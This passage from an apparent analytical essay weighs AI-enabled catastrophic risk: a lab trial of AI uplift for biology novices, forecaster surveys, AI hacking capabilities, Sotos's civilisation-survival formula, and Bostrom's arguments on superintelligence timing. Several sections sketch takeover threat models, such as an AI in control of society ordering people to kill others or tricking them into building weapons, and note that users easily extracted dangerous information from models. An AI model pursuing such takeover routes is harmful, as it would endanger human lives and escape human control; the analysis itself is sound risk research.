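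Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the comparison in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the leading language models of summer 2025 with the safety filters switched off, while the other 76 had only the rest of the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted tasks that resemble the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial was harmless. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

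Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

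One reason for the gap between the two studies is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognising healthy cells by eye. Both groups in the laboratory study named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Beginners also struggle to notice when a model is wrong. The models often gave incorrect answers about which pieces of DNA to use. The AI group requested materials sooner than the other group but was no more likely to request the right ones. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

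Some participants may have used the models badly. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model explain what had gone wrong. But people who used the models more did no better in the cell-growing task, so more practice might not have changed much.

Nine successes among 153 people are too few to show whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

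The trial might overstate what a beginner could do in real life, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into a complete project. It might also understate the danger, because models have improved a lot since summer 2025 and a determined attacker could spend longer than eight weeks. According to METR, companies released four new frontier models during the trial.

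The trial also tested only beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. If so, a disaffected graduate student would be more worrying than the participants in either study.

### What forecasters expected

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Both groups estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities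 Test.

Most of the participants did not expect that to happen until after 2030, but o3 had already done it by April 2025. A second survey suggests that the experts would not put the yearly risk at 1.5% even now that this has happened.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial before they came out. Here is how many beginners they expected to complete the core tasks, taking the middle forecast in each group:

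| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the furthest out. They greatly overestimated how well beginners would do, even without AI.

The same people estimated the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, and their median was 0.3%. A different group had earlier estimated that the risk would rise to 1.5% if a model passed a certain test, which o3 had done by the time of the later survey. The two surveys are not strictly comparable, because the groups differed and the later question also covered outbreaks that cause a trillion dollars of damage. But the 1.5% may have been a guess about what a high score would mean, and high scores may have become less alarming once models had them.

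After the forecasters learned the results of the trial, their median estimate of the risk fell to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. They put the risk at 0.7% if a repeat of the trial were to find that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The forecasters had expected AI to pass the tests much later than it did and to help beginners in the laboratory much more than it did. Their estimates of epidemic risk are harder to check, so they deserve at least as much caution as those forecasts.

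Experts in the 2025 survey thought that fairly ordinary measures could remove most of the danger added by AI. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. This fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts assumed that these measures were in place, though, and early safeguards were not very effective. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information from the models.

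### Attack and defence in computer security

In software, the same AI can help attackers and defenders at almost the same time. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review distinguishes two skills. An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then work out how to exploit it, for instance by designing an input that makes the program run the attacker's own code.

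Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them about exploiting flaws, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of three to 13 months. Some sceptics had said it was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI explains that they relied partly on results for an early version of Mythos Preview, and on tests too easy to show a difference between the two models.

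The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in access to its models for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on the search. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on it, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, however, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers.

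The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests with simulated computer networks. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement in multi-step attacks. But AISI could not tell whether the model could do much against well-defended systems, Tom Quinn reported for the technology news site Digit.

Defenders can use both skills. If the maker of a program finds a flaw before attackers do, a single correction protects everyone who installs it. Exploiting flaws also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real, so programmers waste less time on false alarms. Two security companies that used Mythos Preview, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, said that it could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor flaws to fix.

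Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by IAPS, a US think tank on AI policy, calls this "differential access". Palo Alto Networks said that Mythos Preview and similar models did a year's worth of security testing in less than three weeks.

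The head start was short. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic announced the release in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. In September, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability on the company's own scale. On one test of exploiting known flaws, Astra scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for OpenAI's previous best model.

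Finding a flaw also doesn't protect anyone until someone writes a fix and users install it. Publishing the fix may show attackers where to look in older versions. Epoch AI expects that if models like Mythos become widely available, people will have to install fixes much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. The early figures show that defenders can find flaws faster with AI, but not whether anyone is installing the fixes faster.

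### How far this reaches towards extinction

The proofs and physics problems strongly support the premise that AI speeds up research, at least where a computer can check the work. The protein experiments support it more weakly, because AI produces designs quickly but they still have to be tested in a laboratory. The trial with beginners is some evidence that mid-2025 models did not make biological weapons much easier to build, though the result might be different with better models or more skilled users.

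The evidence on defences is mixed. Project Glasswing shows that defenders can benefit first if a company chooses to help them, which is evidence that defence doesn't always fall behind. But defenders had only a few weeks before similar models reached the public, and the most promising safeguards in biology depend on laws and companies' cooperation.

None of this comes close to showing a risk of extinction. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be a disaster, but it would kill about one person in 80,000. If the yearly risk of such an epidemic really rose from 0.3% to 1.5%, the chance of at least one in a decade would rise from about 3% to 14%. That would be a strong reason to act, but it is very weak evidence about the chance of an epidemic that nobody survives. The wave of successful cyberattacks that Epoch AI describes could do great damage to hospitals or power grids but would leave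 nearly everyone alive.

The acceleration argument depends on AI helping capable people invent something much worse than existing weapons. A trial in which beginners try to make a known, harmless virus cannot test that. METR wants researchers to start developing trials with teams of experts, but warns that these will be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students, success is hard to define when the goal is a new discovery, and the work itself could be dangerous. Even the trial with beginners cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year.

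## Whether the risk belongs to AI or to the weapons it would use

If a cult used an AI model to help design a plague, AI and biotechnology would both have contributed to the deaths. Under the acceleration argument, such a plague is a risk from AI. John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, classes it as a risk from biotechnology. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021), he argues that a superintelligence would add little to the danger that people with modern biology already pose, and that worrying about superintelligence draws attention away from the weapons.

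### Deciders and weapons

Sotos splits every threat into a "central system", which decides what to do, and "peripheral systems", which act on the world. The central system might be a person, a computer or the two together. Peripheral systems include nuclear weapons, biotechnology and even words, since a pamphlet can help start a revolution. An intelligence with no peripheral systems can't hurt anyone, however clever or malicious it is.

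Sotos concludes that the danger lies in the peripheral systems an AI would use, rather than in its intelligence. An asteroid has no intelligence but could end civilisation. Stalin was not superintelligent, but the Soviet security apparatus enabled him to kill a million people in 1937 and 1938. Sotos points out that Stalin could not have done so in Switzerland, where he would have had no such apparatus.

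That is true, but the same apparatus would presumably have killed far fewer people under a milder ruler. The deaths depended on both Stalin and his police, so the example doesn't show that only the police mattered.

Sotos has a better argument about timing. He uses "savant" for software that far outdoes people in only one or a few fields, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold. He claims people with savants will be able to carry out each of a superintelligence's threats before any superintelligence exists. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, for example, a superintelligence designs a deadly microbe and tricks people into making it. Sotos thinks malicious people would design and make one sooner, using savants and their own laboratories. He describes designing a microbe as a search through an astronomical number of possible genomes, which software can narrow without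 general intelligence.

Sotos adds that savants for biology must come before superintelligence, because a superintelligence excels at biology by definition. This shows only that they can't come later, since one general system could become good at biology and everything else at the same time. The distinction between savants and general systems has also blurred since 2021, because the OpenAI models that can design proteins also write code and solve physics problems. These models are neither savants in Sotos's sense nor superintelligences. Still, people can misuse such a system well before it outdoes them in nearly every field, which is most of what Sotos has to show.

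### A formula for how long civilisation lasts

Sotos measures how much a superintelligence would add to the risk using a formula from *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017), his earlier paper about why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. In the formula, N is the number of people or groups able to end civilisation, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year, through malice, madness or a mistake. Sotos counts the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, so his figures include disasters from which humanity might eventually recover.

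If everyone acts independently, civilisation gets through one year with probability (1 − P) to the power N, and through y years with probability (1 − P) to the power Ny. Setting this equal to one half and solving for y gives the median survival time:

median survival time = ln(0.5) ÷ (N × ln(1 − P))

If N people could each end civilisation, and each has a small probability P of doing so in any year, civilisation has an even chance of lasting roughly 0.69 ÷ (N × P) years. Sotos imagines 3,000 molecular biologists who know how to end civilisation, each with a one-in-a-million chance of doing it in any year. The yearly risk is then about 0.3%, and civilisation has an even chance of lasting 231 years.

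Sotos at first assumes that a superintelligence is exactly as dangerous as one of the biologists. Adding it to 3,000 biologists raises N to 3,001 and shortens the median by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is only 23 years, and the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours. The reduction is roughly inversely proportional to the square of N, which is why Sotos thinks the first superintelligence might matter no more than one extra biologist.

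Most of this result comes from the assumption that the machine is no more dangerous than a biologist, which Sotos shows how to relax. As long as nobody's yearly chance of ending civilisation exceeds about 10%, an actor k times as dangerous as the others counts as k people. A superintelligence 100 times as dangerous as a biologist therefore counts as 100 biologists. Sotos calls this "hardly a newsworthy event", although it would shorten the median by more than seven years.

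He then considers a far more murderous machine, with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year. His rule counts this machine as 50,000 people. He doesn't calculate the new median, but putting that number into his formula cuts it from 231 years to about 13. The table shows this and some other cases, all assuming that each person has a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation each year.

| Who could end civilisation | Median survival time |
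|---|---|
| 3,000 people | 231 years |
| 3,000 people and an AI as dangerous as one of them | 28 days less |
| 3,000 people and an AI as dangerous as 100 of them | 224 years |
| 3,000 people and an AI with a 5% chance each year | 13 years |
| 30,000 people | 23 years |
| 30,000 people and an AI with a 5% chance each year | 9 years |

The effect of a superintelligence in this model can therefore be trivial or decisive, depending almost entirely on the P Sotos gives it. He took the 5% from a 2008 survey, which estimated the chance that a superintelligence would kill a billion people before 2100, and generously made it a yearly chance. Spread over those 92 years, it comes to less than 0.06% a year, and the median would fall only to about 195 years. But the survey figure allows for the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence by 2100, so the yearly chance should be higher once a dangerous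 one exists.

Sotos also gives an example that works against his title. The world had 2,755 billionaires in 2021, and he supposes that each could afford to create a plague that would end civilisation. If each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing so, civilisation's median survival time is 251 years. If one of them has a 15% chance instead, the median falls to 4.2 years. One sufficiently dangerous actor can pose more risk than thousands of ordinary ones, and people who fear an AI takeover believe superintelligence would be such an actor. In the earlier paper, Sotos also mentions the extreme case of an actor certain to end civilisation, for which the survival time is zero.

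He replies that 50,000 people having the power to end civilisation is a nearer and more likely prospect than software that wants to kill everyone. He may be right, but that is a judgement about how likely each danger is, which we can't get from the formula.

### When more people have the means

The table also shows that AI could shorten the median even if it never decides to harm anyone. If savant software, or an ordinary chatbot, raises the number of capable people from 3,000 to 30,000, the median falls from 231 years to 23.

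Sotos accepts this acceleration argument. He writes that software that greatly increased the number of people able to make plagues would probably be the most dangerous software development on Earth. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) similarly treats the chance of an engineered pandemic as proportional to the number of people with the necessary skills and access, and warns that AI assistants could multiply that number, and therefore the chance, by orders of magnitude. The disagreement is partly about labels, since Sotos applies "unimportance" to superintelligence, not to AI in general.

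His figure of 28 days can also mislead readers who consider only one newcomer at a time. The 3,001st person shortens the median by 28 days and each later person shortens it by less, but 27,000 newcomers together shorten it by 208 years. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) raises a similar problem with Anthropic's safety policy, which at the time judged models individually. Several models might each fall below the threshold for catastrophic risk but together exceed it.

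The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected the risk to grow more slowly than the number of capable people. They put it at 0.3% if 5% of beginners succeeded with AI in a repeat of the laboratory trial, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did.

Sotos's formula can roughly account for these three figures, though they seem at first to count against him. They lie close to a straight line, with about 0.2% of risk left even if no beginner succeeded. His formula predicts roughly this if trained biologists, governments and laboratory accidents already account for the 0.2% and beginners add to it. But the forecasts concern disasters much smaller than the end of civilisation, where the same pattern might not hold.

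### The ceiling on added risk

Sotos's other main argument concerns incremental risk, the risk that a new danger adds to the existing risk. Because the total probability cannot exceed 100%, a new danger can add less when the existing risk is higher. If human biologists already had a 99% chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, even the most dangerous superintelligence could add only one percentage point.

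More generally, if existing dangers carry a total risk b, and AI alone would carry an independent risk a, then AI adds a × (1 − b) to the total. If b is 99%, AI adds only a hundredth of its own risk.

However, the risk in Sotos's main example is far below the 99%. Over 20 years, 3,000 people who each have a one-in-a-million yearly chance carry a total risk of about 6%. An AI with a 5% yearly chance would raise this to about 66%.

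Because the total risk cannot exceed 100%, AI can add much less to it if far more people have the means to cause a catastrophe. Sotos counts about 180,000 people who wrote at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a plague that ended civilisation, the median time until this happened would be 3.8 years, and the 20-year risk would be about 97%. The same murderous AI would then add less than two percentage points.

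Writing five papers on genetic techniques is very weak evidence that somebody could end civilisation, though, and Sotos calls this part of his paper speculative. On those figures, civilisation had slightly less than a 40% chance of surviving from the paper's publication to the end of 2026. Its survival is mild evidence that the figures are too high. Nobody has made a microbe that could end civilisation, either. Sotos says only that nobody can rule one out, so he is comparing two speculative technologies.

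The ceiling also depends on the length of the period. Over a thousand years, the original 3,000 people already pose a 95% risk, so AI could add at most five percentage points, even if it cut the median survival time from 231 years to 13. Most people would consider the loss of those two centuries important.

Total risk cannot exceed 100%, so if AI carried a 99% risk, biotechnology could likewise add at most one percentage point. Sotos puts biotechnology first because the danger from people is already here, but that doesn't mean removing biotechnology would reduce the risk more than removing AI. If each carried a 99% risk, removing only one would still leave a 99% risk.

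Cutting a larger risk does more good than cutting a smaller one by the same amount, but the difference is modest when both risks are small. Suppose one danger has a 20% chance of destroying civilisation and another has a 1% chance. Cutting the larger risk by one percentage point raises the overall chance of survival by 0.99 points, and cutting the smaller by one point raises it by 0.80. The philosopher Adam Elga gives a case like this, in which reducing the larger danger does about 24% more good. He agrees that the difference is modest when humanity has a better than 90% chance of surviving each danger. If all the other dangers together carried a 10% risk, they would reduce the benefit of cutting AI risk by only a tenth.

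Forecasts can also understate the risk of a pandemic under present conditions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes an imaginary forecaster who is certain that a pandemic will happen every year under present conditions, but thinks those conditions have a 90% chance of ending each year. This forecaster would report only a 10% yearly chance of a pandemic. Similarly, someone might give a low figure for pandemics by 2100 because they expect AI to transform the world, or end it, before a pandemic can.

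### What Sotos holds fixed

The formula assumes that every actor is independent. That assumption is doubtful for people, since one person who discovered a way to end civilisation could publish it and give thousands of others the means overnight. It is even more doubtful for AI, because a superintelligence might advise people as well as act for itself. If its arrival also gave 27,000 more people the means to end civilisation, the 28-day figure would leave out nearly all of its effect.

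It isn't obvious how to count copies of an AI. Ten thousand copies that shared one goal and one plan would behave like a single actor. If they acted independently, and each was as dangerous as a biologist, they would raise N from 3,000 to 13,000 and cut the median to 53 years.

N is also unlikely to stay fixed. In one version of the earlier paper's formula, N grows by a constant percentage each year. With 2% growth, the median for an initial 3,000 people falls from 231 years to about 86. Better defences would reduce N, because someone whose microbe no longer works can't end civilisation. Sotos doubts that defences will keep up, since a microbe can spread before anyone has made and distributed a treatment, and defenders have to prepare for every kind of attack.

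Comparing weapons by how many people could use them also works only if those people are about equally dangerous. Sotos argues that the weapon with the most potential users accounts for most of the total risk. This puts biotechnology well ahead of nuclear weapons, for which he counts only the leaders of the United States and Russia. But if each leader had a 1% chance of ending civilisation in a given year, the two together would pose as much risk as 20,000 biologists who each had a one-in-a-million chance.

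Most importantly, Sotos holds the list of weapons fixed. His chart of threats does include "new inventions", which only a malevolent superintelligence can produce, but he argues that a superintelligence would not need to invent anything if people had left plagues and nuclear weapons ready for it to use. This is reasonable while those weapons remain poorly guarded. But Sotos wants people to guard them better, and if they succeeded, new inventions would become a larger part of the remaining danger.

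A superintelligence might not need a special weapon. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to a report by the think tank RAND, argues that an AI already in control of society could order one part of the population to kill the rest. It could also trick a few people into building weapons, and it would have no need to hurry. In Sotos's terms, its peripheral systems would be governments, armies and ordinary communication, which people can't lock away like a stock of smallpox. However, the reply assumes that the AI has already taken control, and much of the dispute between the two sides is about whether it could.

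Sotos is more convincing about the period before that. Even a superintelligence with a perfect plan might have to wait for physical things, such as seven billion doses of vaccine-resistant smallpox, and people could use the delay to stop it. He points out that snakes kill about 100,000 people a year, so a less intelligent creature can defeat a more intelligent one. Securing dangerous laboratories and weapons would also help against human attackers, whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence.

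### Counting the same risk twice

As a made-up example, suppose the risk of an existential pandemic this century is 1% without advanced AI and 4% with it, because AI helps people design viruses. Suppose also that the risk would be zero without modern biotechnology.

| | Without advanced AI | With advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without biotechnology | 0% | 0% |
| With biotechnology | 1% | 4% |

In the world that has both, removing AI would lower the four-point risk by three percentage points, and removing biotechnology would lower it by all four. One could correctly attribute three quarters of the risk to AI, or all of it to biotechnology. These attributions add up to seven points because the three points that require both technologies are counted twice.

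The risk attributed to AI also depends on the order of counting. Counting biotechnology first attributes one point to it and three to AI, while counting AI first attributes nothing to AI and all four points to biotechnology. Sotos counts people with savants and biotechnology first. His total therefore already includes the risk that savants add before he counts the superintelligence, so the further risk from the superintelligence could hardly have looked large.

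One could split the three shared points equally, which gives AI 1.5 points and biotechnology 2.5. These add up to four, but they don't describe what would happen if either technology were removed, which is usually what a person choosing between projects wants to know.

The same thing happens with real forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%. Their estimate rose to 1.25% if AI helped half of all non-experts to make influenza, and fell back to 0.4% if safeguards such as DNA screening were added. Starting from 1.25%, removing the AI capability would therefore lower the risk by 0.95 percentage points, adding the safeguards would lower it by 0.85, and removing modern biology would presumably eliminate most of it. A regulator could attribute nearly the same risk to AI, to biology or to the lack of a screening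 law.

Some researchers avoid the problem by separating the sources of risk from the factors that make them worse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) treats unaligned artificial general intelligence as a source and ordinary AI as a factor that can worsen pandemics. Besides helping someone design a virus, ordinary AI might spread misinformation that makes people refuse vaccines, which would make natural pandemics deadlier too.

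Anyone who ranks AI against biotechnology therefore has to explain what each category covers. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risk from "unaligned artificial intelligence", but Michael Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, could not tell whether the estimate includes an obedient AI used by a malicious person, or an AI that makes nuclear war more likely. If it leaves these out, the total risk from AI could be higher than Ord's figure. The definition of "AI" also matters, because a list that puts Sotos's savants under biotechnology will make AI look much safer.

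Anyone ranking the risks also has to define "the risk from AI." It might mean the chance that an AI system directly causes the catastrophe, or the amount by which the total risk would fall without AI. For the second meaning, the forecaster has to specify what else stays the same, such as the state of biotechnology and the laws on selling DNA. For either meaning, the forecaster has to specify the period and how to treat a second catastrophe that follows a first. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a collection of forecasts from the website Metaculus, lists AI and biotechnology separately, but its author warns that the risks are probably not independent, since one catastrophe could make another worse.

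The way risks are counted can change which technology ranks first. If the example includes a 2% risk of an AI takeover that involves no biology, alongside the made-up pandemic, then biotechnology ranks first by direct cause, with 4% against 2% for AI. But AI ranks first when each technology is measured by how much the total risk would fall without it, which is about five percentage points for AI and four for biotechnology.

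## Whether AI would also remove other dangers

The total risk might be higher without AI, even if AI is the largest single risk, because a superintelligence that did what people wanted could protect them from other dangers. Suppose that over a century AI carries a 6% risk of existential catastrophe, molecular nanotechnology 5% and engineered pandemics 4%. Without AI, the other two carry a combined risk of 8.8%. But if AI arrives before either of them has caused a catastrophe, and a safe AI then removes both dangers, the total risk is 6%.

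### Why the order of arrival matters

Bostrom argued in 2003 that superintelligence should arrive before nanotechnology. If superintelligence is possible, he wrote, somebody will probably build it sooner or later, so humanity will have to face that risk anyway. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive its use in war or terrorism and then survive superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it could protect them from nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology's self-copying robots would do nothing to make a later AI safe. He concluded that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" would minimise the overall risk.

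If each technology carries a 5% risk, the chance of surviving both is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, so the total risk is 9.75%. The table compares this with other made-up cases.

| What happens | AI's own risk | Remaining risk from nanotechnology | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology first | 5% | 5% | 9.75% |
| AI first, and it removes the other danger | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| AI first, and it removes half of the other danger | 5% | 2.5% | 7.4% |
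| AI first, but in a hurry | 10% | 0% | 10% |

Developing AI before nanotechnology nearly halves the total risk, but only if doing so doesn't make AI much more dangerous. If rushing doubles AI's own risk to 10%, the total is slightly higher than if nanotechnology had come first.

Nanotechnology might also make a later AI more dangerous. Bostrom expected it to produce very powerful computers. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on part of his 2014 book, he thought better hardware would let people build AI by brute force, with less understanding of how it works. If this raised AI's risk from 5% to 8%, the total risk with nanotechnology first would be 12.6%.

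The argument depends heavily on somebody eventually building superintelligence. If people could avoid ever building it, they would face only the 5% risk from nanotechnology, which is the same level of risk as if AI came first and removed the nanotechnology risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, want a global ban on advanced AI with no end date. But Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that even they seem to want someone to build it after a very long delay.

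### State risk and step risk

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom extended the argument to dangers in general. He expected a superintelligence to virtually eliminate natural risks such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and pandemics, or at least make them survivable by settling people in space. These risks were already comparatively small. More importantly, he thought a superintelligence would reduce accidents with new technologies, because it would make fewer mistakes than people and better recognise when to take precautions.

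That leaves the question of how fast to develop AI. A state risk grows with the time spent in a dangerous condition, whereas a step risk arises once, during a transition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives an asteroid collision as an example of a state risk, since if nobody can deflect the asteroid, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. The arrival of superintelligence is the clearest example of a step risk, since taking twice as long over it would not generally double the danger. A state risk is a reason to leave the dangerous condition quickly, but whether to hurry through a step risk depends on whether waiting makes the step safer.

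Human-made dangers can be state risks too. In Sotos's example, 3,000 biologists who could each end civilisation together pose a risk of about 0.3% every year for as long as the situation lasts.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the two kinds of risk against each other. It is worth waiting another year as long as the delay improves the chance of a safe transition, in proportion, by more than the risk from everything else in that year. Suppose that AI would carry a 10% risk if people launched it today, that safety research cuts this by a tenth each year, and that a successful AI would remove all other dangers. With Sotos's 0.3% a year as the background risk, the best time to launch is after 12 years:

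| Years of waiting | Risk from other dangers in the meantime | AI's own risk at launch | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 12 | 3.5% | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| 40 | 11.3% | 0.15% | 11.5% |

If the background risk were 1% a year instead, it would barely be worth waiting a single year.

Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who cared only about their own survival should accept even more risk. Spreading AI safety techniques might therefore not always reduce existential risk, presumably because such people might launch an AI they would otherwise have put off if a technique made it somewhat safer.

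In 2014, Bostrom thought the state risks before AI were low compared with AI's step risk. *Superintelligence 27* explains that this was a big part of why he thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad from an "impersonal" perspective, which also counts the people who might live in the future. He still wanted superintelligence to come before nanotechnology, but that doesn't mean he wanted it "as soon as possible".

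Kenzi Amodei, whose disagreements with the chapter appear in the same notes, thought he might have underestimated the other dangers. There are about 10²² detectable stars, yet nobody has seen a sign of a civilisation spreading through space, so some step towards becoming such a civilisation must be extremely hard to get past. This step is known as the Great Filter. If it lies in humanity's future, it probably isn't an AI takeover, because an AI that colonised space would be as visible as the civilisation that built it. A future filter would therefore suggest dangers that strike before superintelligence, and so a higher state risk.

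I would not put much weight on this argument, though it is clever. The hard step may be in the past, since nobody knows how difficult it is for life to begin. One reader also pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers without then colonising the universe.

### Whether a superintelligence would provide the protection

All of this assumes the AI is safe. The calculation partly accounts for the danger from AI, since the 5% is the chance that the AI itself causes the catastrophe. But the benefit shrinks as that chance grows, because an AI can remove other dangers only if people survive its arrival. With a 50% risk from AI and 5% from nanotechnology, the total risk is 52.5% if nanotechnology comes first and 50% if AI does. The order then matters far less than making the AI safer.

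A superintelligence might also bring nanotechnology. Bostrom expected the first one to develop molecular manufacturing quickly, so "AI first" could mean that both arrive almost together. His argument therefore has to assume that the AI would control the new technology. This is plausible if one superintelligence has no rivals, which he thought quite possible in 2003, but much less plausible if several companies and countries each have one, because any of them could develop the same weapons. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom writes that it is unclear which AI developer is ahead and that any lead is a few months.

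Protection by AI could also be unpleasant. To stop anyone from secretly building a plague or a self-copying robot, an AI might have to watch every laboratory and workshop on Earth, and whoever controlled that system could use it to rule permanently. Deflecting an asteroid or making vaccines quickly would need no surveillance. The hardest case is a weapon of the kind Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin. But even without AI, people would have to choose between surveillance and the danger of such a weapon, and a worldwide ban on AI would also need intrusive enforcement.

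Even if the protection eventually worked, attackers could benefit first. Bostrom now thinks that if systems just short of human-level AI change death rates dramatically, they will more likely raise them. Such systems could help people make biological weapons or swarms of armed drones, whereas new medicines need long trials before they save many lives. In the two-technology example, an extra 5% risk during this period would bring the total back to 9.75%, even if the superintelligence that followed was safe and removed every other danger.

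He takes this as a reason to keep any pause short once such systems exist. It could equally be a reason for people to prepare their defences before building the systems.

### Building defences first

The same chapter of *Superintelligence* discusses an alternative to relying on a superintelligence for protection, called differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Suppose that better vaccines, air filters and controls on dangerous materials cut the other danger from 5% to 1% before either technology arrives. The total risk is then 5.95% if the other technology comes first, and 5% if AI comes first and removes the remaining danger. Racing to build AI first would lower the total risk by less than one percentage point, so the race would be a mistake if it raised AI's own risk from 5% to 6%.

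Such defences would also work if the AI proved unable or unwilling to help, or if several rival AIs spread the dangerous technology. People can use today's AI to build these defences. Project Glasswing, for example, gave defenders a head start in finding software flaws without anyone having to build a superintelligence.

Nobody can prepare a specific defence against a weapon nobody has thought of, and a vaccine wouldn't stop a hostile superintelligence from using other means. Defences reduce the need to hurry, but somebody still has to make the AI safe.

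### Bostrom's recent work on timing

Bostrom now thinks superintelligence is fairly close. In *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, Al-Sibai (2025) quotes him as saying the world is "on the track towards" artificial general intelligence (AGI). On his website, Bostrom describes the birth of superintelligence as "presumably not very far off".

In the 2026 paper, Bostrom asks when to launch superintelligence if only the interests of people already alive count. He compares the launch to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if their yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Under these assumptions, an immediate launch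 increases average life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

The 1,400-year figure is an assumption of the model, though IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) put it in its headline. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

Bostrom says that the risk can represent the expected share of people who die at launch. Killing 97% of humanity to give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years each would then count as an improvement under the simple model, since 3% of 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40. Most people would find that monstrous, which suggests that average life expectancy leaves out something important.

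People can also wait for AI to become safer. In the basic version of his timing model, without any discounting of future years, the best delay is:

best delay in years = (1 ÷ r) × ln(p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁))

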